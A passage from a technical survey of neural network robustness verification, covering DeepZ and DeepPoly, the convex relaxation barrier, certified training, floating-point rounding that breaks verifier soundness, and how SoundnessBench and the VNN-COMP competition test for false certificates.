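Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with a limit of ten minutes per run. On their largest network, which had 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ proved 97% of the digit images robust at radius 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds each. A year earlier, Reluplex had taken hours for some queries on networks with 300 ReLUs.

On a smaller convolutional network with 34,688 hidden units, DeepZ verified 97% of the images at radius 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. The average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds, because a larger radius leaves more ReLUs undecided and each undecided ReLU adds a noise symbol. For the other 63% of images at radius 0.3, the result is "unknown". On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepZ verified 50% of the images on a network with 62,464 hidden units, at a radius of only 0.006.

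These figures depend on how the networks were trained as well as on the verifier. Singh and colleagues trained all of these large networks with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training to make networks easier to prove robust. On a fully connected digit network with 3,010 hidden units and adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs produced by an attack, DeepZ proved 95% of the images robust at radius 0.04. It proved 97% robust at more than twice that radius on a network almost thirty times as large. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

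*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner comparison. Salman and colleagues trained the same small digit classifier, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, once with adversarial training and once with certified training, which uses a certifier's bounds in place of an attack. They ran the same verifiers on both networks at radius 0.1. As in the MIPVerify results, the error under attack includes images the network misclassifies without an adversary.

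| | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test error | 3.33% | 4.09% |
| Error shown by counterexamples from an exact solver | 16.25% | 14.45% |
| Upper limit on the error from the exact solver, one hour allowed | 34.37% | 14.45% |
| Upper limit from the triangle relaxation | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| Upper limit from a faster, cruder relaxation | 71.34% | 18.32% |

With the triangle relaxation as the verifier, changing only the training lowers the upper limit on error from 61.59% to 17.24%. Little of that drop needs to come from better robustness. The exact solver showed that the adversarially trained network's true error was at most 34.37%, so the triangle relaxation failed to certify at least 27% of the images even though the network was robust on them. For the network with certified training, that share was under 3%.

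### DeepPoly and the choice of a lower line

A year after DeepZ, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly to address DeepZ's loss of precision at larger radii. DeepPoly gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, which need not be parallel as they are in DeepZ. For an undecided ReLU, the upper bound is the top side of the triangle. DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, because keeping both could make the number of constraints explode from layer to layer. To leave the smaller area, it keeps y ≥ 0 when u is at most −l, and y ≥ z otherwise. The resulting area is never larger than that of DeepZ's parallelogram.

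DeepPoly bounds the margin by working backwards through the network. Layer by layer, it replaces each ReLU output with a linear bound until only the network's inputs are left. In the 0.6 network, it replaces y₁ with its upper bound, (x + 1)/2, and y₂ with its lower bound, 0. The margin is then at least 0.1 − x/2, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1.

DeepPoly's bound of −0.4 is no better than the interval bound and worse than DeepZ's, although DeepPoly was more precise than DeepZ in its developers' experiments. A smaller area around each ReLU usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee a better bound at the output. The difference here comes from the slope of the lower line for y₂. Any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU, so all of these slopes are sound. DeepPoly's choice of α = 0 gives −0.4, DeepZ's slope of 0.25 gives −0.275, and α = 0.5 gives −0.15 because the x terms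 cancel.

DeepPoly also proved robustness to image rotations, which no earlier system had done. It divided the range of angles into smaller pieces and proved robustness for each one separately.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle gives the example network a bound of −0.15, and no slope gives a higher one. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of an undecided ReLU. A method that relaxes each ReLU separately to a convex set therefore can't give a higher bound than the triangle.

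Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to nearly all the fast certifiers of the time, including DeepZ, Fast-Lin and DeepPoly. Some certifiers instead use the dual problem, a related optimisation problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the original minimum. Salman and colleagues proved that the best dual bound equals the best bound from the triangles, and called this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

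Salman and colleagues then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. The best possible triangles require the tightest l and u for every neuron, so the verifier has to solve separate linear programs for each one. They did this on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. For the adversarially trained network in the table above, solving these programs lowered the upper limit on the error from 71.34% to 61.59%, still far above the 34.37% from the exact solver.

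They also used an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample for ten digit images. On networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the estimate was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius these relaxations could certify. With certified training, it was less than 1.5 times that radius. Part of the gap may come from the attack missing nearer counterexamples, a weakness the comparison with the exact solver doesn't have.

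### Relaxing several neurons together

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, proposes one way past the barrier. Its method, k-ReLU, relaxes up to k ReLUs in a layer jointly, with a single convex set around their combined behaviour. In the example network, y₁ − y₂ is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. A joint relaxation can therefore include the inequality y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5, which the separate triangles don't imply. The margin is then at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, the exact minimum, and the certifier proves the network robust at radius 1.

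*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes such joint sets faster and verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces a relaxation that is tighter than the triangle but still treats one ReLU at a time. It relates the ReLU's output to each of the neuron's incoming values instead of only to their weighted sum.

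Joint relaxation of a whole network takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, apply it to a small selection of neurons and relax the rest one by one. They choose these neurons with the rules verifiers use to decide which ReLU to split, because those rules are already designed to find where separate relaxation is too loose. Adding the method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more robustness queries on fully connected digit networks and cut the running time by 17%.

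Joint relaxation still doesn't make a certifier complete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* with a small network whose first ReLU layer outputs two numbers, u₁ and u₂. The layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the first layer can produce. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0. A method that encloses each layer's outputs in a convex set therefore gets a lower bound of 0 at best, however many neurons it treats together.

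Mao and colleagues prove that such a relaxation can have arbitrarily large error, and that it remains incomplete when it spans any fixed number of layers. They also show how to reach completeness, either by rewriting the network with extra ReLUs that leave its function unchanged or by dividing the input region into convex pieces.

### Certified training and its price

How provable a network is depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes. The network

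g(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

returns exactly the same margin as the 0.6 network for every x. Plain intervals are enough to certify it. For x between −1 and 1, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the outer one between 0 and 0.5, and the margin between 0.1 and 0.6, which is exactly the true range. The 0.6 network defeated all three relaxations in the table because it subtracts one function of x from another, and g avoids that subtraction.

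This rewriting has limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies which functions can be computed by a ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Such a network exists for every convex piecewise linear function of one input with the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations, but not with intervals. With two inputs, even the triangle can fail. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that it can't exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

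The goal of certified training is a network that a certifier can prove robust. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Adversarial training computes the loss at the worst point an attack finds in the perturbation set. Certified training instead computes it from a certifier's lower bounds on the margins, so it is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. Reducing this loss raises the lower bounds, and the network has a certificate when they are positive.

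Training with plain intervals has consistently produced better networks than training with tighter linear relaxations. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, review two findings that may explain this. Tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, and training with intervals produces networks on which interval bounds are tight. But training with intervals alone constrains the network so strongly that it loses accuracy, so recent methods combine an interval loss with a loss from an attack. The combined loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still sound because a separate sound verifier checks the network after training.

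Melis and colleagues train a "student" network using an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. The student's loss combines the interval loss with a term that is lower when the student's answers on attacked images match the teacher's answers on the originals. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2 or 8 steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255.

| Largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
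|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, the student loses 9.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and 4 points of accuracy under attack, but the verifier can certify almost two thirds of the test images. The teachers' "about 0" comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. Even if it could certify a quarter of all images, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time.

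At 8/255, ordinary accuracy drops by almost 20 points, to 53.69%, and just over a third of the images receive a certificate. Melis and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff by changing the weight of the interval loss. In their tests on a larger set of photographs, lowering that weight raised ordinary accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but certified accuracy collapsed when the network became too hard to verify. Their student network had the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks they compared at 8/255. SortNet, which has no ReLUs and whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design, did better at that radius, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% ordinary accuracy.

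## Where floating-point arithmetic breaks soundness

The proofs behind Reluplex, MIPVerify and DeepZ apply to networks that compute with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of each operation to fit. Single precision, the usual default for running networks, has 24 binary digits, and double precision, which Gurobi uses internally, has 53.

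The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but computing it from left to right in single precision gives 0. In binary, 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217 has 25 digits, one too many for single precision. The two nearest single-precision numbers, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, are equally close, and under the standard rule for ties, the sum rounds to 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴. In double precision 16,777,217 fits, and the answer is 1.

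The order of addition also affects the result. In single precision, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1. A neuron's input is often a sum of hundreds of terms, so its value depends slightly on the precision and on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A certifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the ideal network, which computes with real numbers, even though the certifier rounds. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output of the deployed network, whose arithmetic may vary from run to run. Even when the certifier's code has no ordinary bugs, rounding can break a certificate in three ways. The solver's rounding can give a wrong answer about the ideal network, the deployed network can round differently from the certifier, or the deployed network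 may have no fixed arithmetic for the certifier to copy.

### A solver that rounds away the counterexample

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) attacks MIPVerify with a network in which one neuron's maximum value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The true maximum is 1, and the rest of the network changes the predicted class when the neuron reaches it. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The order in which MIPVerify's solver adds the terms depends on internal heuristics that a user can't easily control. If the solver adds the 1 to ω before subtracting ω, rounding removes the 1 even in double precision. The solver then treats the neuron as always inactive and reports that no counterexample exists.

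Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify with three different solvers on 500 variants of the network, with 17 values of ω each. Every run missed the counterexamples. They then built the same mechanism into the digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had found an exact error of 4.38% at radius 0.1. Changing one pixel by about 0.05 switched the prediction for every test image, so the true error was 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

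Weights as large as 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, but an attacker can spread the multiplication over 20 or 50 layers so that no single weight stands out. Most of these disguised networks also fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues added random noise to every weight, up to a billionth of the weight's size. The two copies of ω then differ by far more than 1 instead of cancelling, so rounding no longer determines whether the neuron is active. The noise disables the backdoor in about half the cases. In a perturbed network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The noise changed neither the original classifier's accuracy nor MIPVerify's result for any test image. Zombori and colleagues offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect that others are possible.

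The same weakness affects other complete verifiers that use floating-point solvers, including Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues implemented in floating-point arithmetic for speed.

### Margins thinner than the rounding error

A solver with no rounding error could still issue a certificate that fails in deployment. Replace the constant 0.6 in the example network of the earlier sections with 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴, about 0.50000006. The lowest margin is then 2⁻²⁴, which is still positive, so a complete certifier has to certify the input at radius 1. At x = 1, the margin is the sum of 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴, −1 and 0.5. In single precision, two of the three orders of addition give the correct 2⁻²⁴. The third adds the two positive numbers first and gets 1 + 2⁻²⁴, which rounds to 1, so the computed margin is zero and the two classes tie.

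Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that trained networks have such inputs too. The lowest margin over the perturbation set changes continuously as the original input moves, so it passes through every small positive value between a robust input and one that the network assigns to another class. A complete certifier certifies every input whose lowest margin is positive, however small.

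To find counterexamples, Jia and Rinard darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They had the verifier return a point in the perturbation set where the margin was close to its minimum. Starting from that point, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that lowered the margin the network actually computed. They ran each network with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, the operation in its first layers. Each implementation rounds differently and needs its own counterexamples.

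They tested 32 digit images and 32 colour photographs on each of the five methods, 320 cases in all, and found a false certificate in 82. The Winograd method accounted for 32 of these, half of its 64 cases, compared with 8 to 18 for each of the others. Winograd convolution rearranges the calculation to use fewer multiplications, and its rounding errors are larger.

Incomplete verifiers are partly protected from rounding error because their bounds are usually loose by much more than that error. Jia and Rinard ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier similar to DeepPoly, on the same digit images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened versions, all of which MIPVerify had certified. This protection fails when an attacker chooses the weights. To save time, verifiers often merge layers whose ReLUs are always active, and the merged layer rounds differently from the layers that the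 network runs. Jia and Rinard built a network on which CROWN's certificate was false for all five implementations.

Verifying at a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, for example at 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can design the network to make the rounding error much larger than this slack. Solvers that calculate with exact fractions would remove the verifier's own errors, but their results would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that could do this.

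### When the order of operations is unknown

Interval arithmetic seems well suited to handling floating-point error, because a careful implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays inside the interval. DeepZ similarly rounds the coefficients of its zonotopes outward. Both methods are sound in theory, and the attack on MIPVerify's solver doesn't work on them.

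But the intervals can still miss the value that the deployed network computes. Suppose the network computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision and gets 0. The interval depends on how the verifier does the same sum:

| Verifier's calculation, rounding outward | Resulting interval | Contains the ideal value, 1 | Contains the deployed value, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision, any order | [1, 1] | yes | no |
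| Single precision, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| Single precision, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | [0, 2] | yes | yes |

All three intervals are correct for the ideal network, but only the last contains the deployed network's output, because that verifier happens to use the same precision and order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove more generally that interval bounds can miss a deployed network's output when the verifier doesn't know the order of operations. Calculating in higher precision doesn't help, as the first row shows.

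They then tested ten verifier configurations on networks that behave normally in one computing environment but change their predictions in another. Some of the networks are sensitive to the precision of the arithmetic and others to the order of addition. All ten configurations failed the precision test and the hardest of the ordering tests. None of them is therefore sound in practice, since a single false certificate is enough to refute soundness. However, the networks were built to cause these failures, so the test doesn't show how often a verifier would falsely certify an ordinary network.

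Deployed systems often don't add numbers in a fixed order. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and combine the results, and the grouping can change with the hardware, the software version or the scheduling of a particular run. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same. A verifier can't check them all individually, and a network contains thousands of such sums.

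### Bounds that cover the deployed network

Interval bounds are sound in practice if the deployed network's precision and order of operations are fixed and known. Rounding to the nearest number never gives less than rounding down or more than rounding up. So if the intervals contain the network's values before an operation, they also contain its value afterwards, and this holds from the first layer to the last.

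The order of addition can be fixed in advance. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way of checking neural network computations despite rounding differences, describes tools that work out the order in which a given system adds, and software libraries that produce the same result on every run. It reports that these libraries substantially reduce performance and require substantial engineering effort. The usual file formats for exchanging networks don't record details such as the order of addition. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have concentrated on verification algorithms and treated support from programming languages as secondary.

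Another option is to restrict the numbers the network can use. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Each exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the floating-point error in the sum is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, regardless of the hardware or the order in which the terms are added. Jia and Rinard suggest such quantised networks as a way to get both soundness and completeness, although researchers had studied their training and verification much less.

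Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, instead allows for the worst case over all orders. The method uses a standard limit on the rounding error of a sum of n products, each a weight wᵢ times an activation zᵢ:

error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × Σ|wᵢzᵢ|,

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. (Murray adds a tiny term for products very close to zero.) The limit holds whatever the order of addition. For the three-term sum above, with weights of 1, it is about 6, so the computed value must lie roughly between −5 and 7. That range safely includes both 0 and 1, but it is so wide that it can't even give the sign.

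The usual Lipschitz test, that the margin exceeds L times the radius ε, doesn't work for the deployed network, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, and no value of L allows for that. Murray's certifier therefore keeps the constant of the ideal network and requires

computed margin at x₀ > Lε + E₀ + E_B.

E₀ bounds the rounding error at the original input x₀, and E_B bounds it at every point of the perturbation set. The proof goes from the computed margin at x₀ to the real margin there, then to the real margin at any other point in the set, and finally to the computed margin at that point. Each step accounts for one of the three terms on the right. Murray also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified.

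The table shows the share of test inputs certified for four of Murray's six networks in single precision, with the radius measured as straight-line distance. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measured values to tighten the limits on rounding error.

| Dataset | Radius | Ideal network | Deployed network | Deployed network, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
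| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST (62 letters and digits) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Inputs that lose their certificate become "unknown", so the method gains soundness but becomes less complete. The loss of completeness is small except on CIFAR-10. The EMNIST network has the same hidden layers, so network size can't explain the difference. Murray attributes it to the task. The CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the radius, and the limit on rounding error grows with the size of the input, while Lε grows only with the radius.

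Other methods can lose much more certified accuracy. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, adds an allowance for rounding at each product. In Murray's tests at single precision, its certified accuracy was 90.46% on an MNIST network but at most 0.02% on four other image networks.

Murray counts DeepZ and DeepPoly as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues say that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of is practically sound. The two claims rest on different assumptions about deployment. Murray assumes a known precision and standard rounding after every operation, which may not hold with fused operations or specialised hardware. Jia and Rinard similarly note that the guarantees of verifiers that track rounding can fail if the network uses Winograd convolution or a less precise number format. They recommend that such verifiers state which implementations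 their results cover.

### Verifying the program itself

A verifier can also work on the program that runs the network, with its actual number formats and order of operations. General software verifiers already analyse C code this way. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight of them on 912 small programs with known correct answers. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

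One of the test functions is SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use as an activation function. In real arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x of about 15.000003. Adding 1 to the larger input makes the denominator slightly more than 16, where the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles, and the denominator rounds up enough to lower the quotient.

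On average, the verifiers answered correctly for 11% of the programs and incorrectly for 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Manino and colleagues conclude that these tools aren't ready for neural networks, although most had improved considerably after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

### Networks that nobody designed to deceive

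Most of the failures above occur only if someone designs the network to cause them. Jia and Rinard left the weights unchanged, but they chose images that the verifier could only just certify. For those images, the certified radius is wrong by a tiny amount, whereas a network designed to fool the verifier can be vulnerable at every test image and still be certified.

Murray tested normally trained networks with a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that makes no rounding errors itself but assumes the network makes none. Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, an attack on the certified images from three test sets found no counterexamples, though it could have missed some. On MNIST, however, Murray's own certifier proves 95.50% of the images robust in single precision, so at most 0.24% of the test set could have a certificate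 that fails only because of rounding.

Murray then changed the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its sum. Adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the next layer makes almost no difference in real arithmetic. But in single precision, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the original signal. The Lipschitz constants stay the same because biases don't affect slopes. The MNIST network's ordinary accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On similarly altered networks, it refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. Murray's new certifier certified none of the images on the altered networks at these radii.

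The evidence suggests that rounding is a minor risk for someone who trains a network in the ordinary way and runs it in single precision. It is a serious risk for a buyer or public authority that certifies a network supplied by somebody else, the situation Zombori and colleagues had in mind. Lower precision also raises the risk. In half precision, which has only 11 significant binary digits, Murray found false certificates on normally trained networks at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. These radii are thousands of times larger than those found in single precision, though still well below the standard radii. Murray's certifier could not certify any input in half precision.

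## How SoundnessBench and the verification competition test soundness

Programming errors, like rounding, can produce false certificates, and these are hard to spot. A verifier that returns "not robust" supplies a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network, but a certificate usually comes with nothing to check. On easy cases, other verifiers can confirm it. On the hardest cases, one verifier may return "robust" while all the others run out of time and no attack finds a counterexample. Nobody then knows whether that verifier is the best of the group or broken.

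In 2023, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, included a set of questions about vision transformers, image classifiers that use the same basic design as language models. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN had contributed the set. No entrant found a counterexample to any of the questions. The verifier Marabou certified every one, but its certificates turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the set was badly suited to exposing such errors because its designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a verifier that certified everything was unlikely to be contradicted.

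### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

*SoundnessBench*, by Zhou, Shen and colleagues, provides cases with a known answer. They chose a point in the perturbation set and then trained a network to misclassify it. The point also had to be hard to find, because many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, and if the attack succeeds, the code that produces certificates never runs.

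The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels, and the radius is 0.2 or 0.5. Zhou and colleagues placed each counterexample by moving every number in the input up or down at random by at least 98% of the radius, so it is close to one corner of the perturbation set. With 75 numbers, the set has 2⁷⁵ corners, about 4 × 10²².

The training loss had two conflicting parts. One raised the score of the wrong class at the planted point until it was 0.01 above that of the right class. It stopped there because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The other part was adversarial training, which removes the counterexamples that an attack finds. Correcting the network at one attacked point often made it misclassify points from earlier rounds, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the points from the last 300 rounds together. When they used only the latest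 round, no counterexample stayed hidden.

They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. All 260 planted points fooled their networks, and in 206 of those cases the attacks found no counterexample. The benchmark contains those 206 cases, across 26 networks, and 260 ordinary cases without a planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume that every correct answer is "not robust".

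The hidden counterexamples lie in very small regions. On two networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each hidden counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point they could find. The average distance was 0.00026 for a perturbation radius of 0.5, and 0.00073 for a radius of 0.2.

### The bugs it found

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per case. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and the similar NeuralSAT, divide a case they can't settle at once into smaller subproblems. Zhou and colleagues ran both in two modes, splitting either the range of a neuron's value or the range of an input. They also tested two versions of Marabou, and PyRAT, a verifier that uses zonotopes. Five networks exposed false certificates:

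| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False certificates, α,β-CROWN | False certificates, NeuralSAT | False certificates, Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 in both modes | 1 in both modes | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 (neurons), 6 (inputs) | 9 (neurons), 3 (inputs) | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
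| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the software library the two verifiers used to compute their bounds. An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of each window. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, so it returned wrong bounds without a warning when the window moved by a different amount. The library's developers fixed the bug using the test cases from *SoundnessBench*, and both verifiers incorporated the fix.

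Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how it works with Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems, but the cause is still unknown. The 2024 version issued no false certificates in these tests, though it doesn't support vision transformers. PyRAT issued none either.

The competition usually checked verifiers against each other. The shared bug shows that agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if both rely on the same code. On the second network in the table, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on nine false certificates when splitting on neurons.

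Passing the benchmark is also limited evidence of soundness. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the perturbation set and the bounds inside the network. On four networks, the first false certificate appeared only after they had shrunk these by 26% to 50%. In a second test, they made the verifiers skip subproblems at random, and false certificates appeared only when 38% to 45% of the new subproblems were dropped at each step. A subtler bug could easily go unnoticed. Some passing results are even weaker evidence, because a verifier that certifies nothing can't issue a false certificate. On the tanh networks and vision transformers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified no cases within the time limit, including the ordinary ones.

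### What a wrong answer costs in the competition

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, whether it is a certificate or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. If p is the share of a verifier's answers that the organisers count as wrong, its average score per answer is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p.

This is positive as long as p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. At that rate, the points from fifteen correct answers cancel the penalty for one wrong one. A team that only wants points therefore does best if its tool answers "robust" whenever that answer is more than 93.75% likely to be correct. The penalty discourages careless guessing, but an unsound tool can still gain points from certificates it hasn't proved.

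In practice the threshold is more lenient, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and its answer is accepted if the counterexample is valid. A false certificate that nobody refutes earns 10 points, the same as a correct one. If the other entrants expose half of a tool's false certificates, the tool breaks even when 12.5% of its answers are false. If they expose fewer than one in sixteen, the tool gains points even when all its certificates are false.

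Some of the competition's questions have known answers. Edoardo Manino contributed networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, much as the hardness proof described earlier does, with 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. The competition also uses a version of SoundnessBench. But Kaulen and colleagues list scoring against known answers only as an idea for future competitions. Under the existing rules, an entrant loses points for a false certificate on SoundnessBench only if another entrant finds a counterexample, and the counterexamples were designed to be hard to find. The 2025 description of the competition's version also states that every case has a counterexample, so it lacks the protection that the ordinary cases gave the original benchmark.

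### SobolBox and the 382 disputed certificates

One entrant, SobolBox by Sarthak Das, was unsound by design. It treats the network as a black box. It evaluates the network at points spread evenly through the perturbation set, then uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it returns "robust".

DeepZ's range contains every output the network can produce, while SobolBox's contains only outputs that its search has reached, so the true range may be wider. In the first section's terms, SobolBox runs an attack and treats the attack's failure as a certificate. Its own description calls these certificates "high-confidence but unsound" but gives no probability of error.

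In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways. Under the strict method, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they ran the network on their own machine. Under the lenient method, they also accepted it if it came within 0.000001 of a violation. They added the lenient method because rounding made some counterexamples work on one kind of hardware and fail on another. The table shows the number of wrong answers in the main part of the competition, including answers of "not robust" with a missing counterexample.

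| Verifier | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox's count of wrong answers rose by 382 although its answers had not changed. The lenient method accepted more counterexamples from other tools, and each one could turn a SobolBox certificate for the same case into a wrong answer. SobolBox's credited certificates fell by the same number, from 1,122 to 740, while its credited counterexamples stayed at 317.

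Some of the 382 certificates may still be correct. For example, the network in the floating-point section whose lowest margin is 2⁻²⁴ is robust, but the lenient method would accept x = 1 as a counterexample. Others may be false, with counterexamples that happened to fail on the organisers' machine. Neither count includes false certificates that no entrant refuted.

Under the strict method, 3.7% of SobolBox's answers were wrong, which is below the break-even rate, and its raw score would be 1,439 × 10 − 55 × 150 = 6,140 points. Under the lenient method, 29% were wrong, which is above that rate, and the raw score would be about −55,000. SobolBox's official total, however, fell only from 593.3 to 529.0.

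The organisers rescale each benchmark so that the best verifier on it gets 100, which partly explains the small drop. Even so, a drop this small makes sense only if a verifier's score on a benchmark can't go below zero, a rule that the published scoring description doesn't mention. If there is such a floor, a tool that has already lost all its points on a benchmark can make more errors there without further penalty.

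### Stricter counterexamples in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that a tolerance changes the question. One verifier can prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both are right. They therefore changed how the competition checks counterexamples:

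- The input must lie within the perturbation set exactly, with no tolerance.
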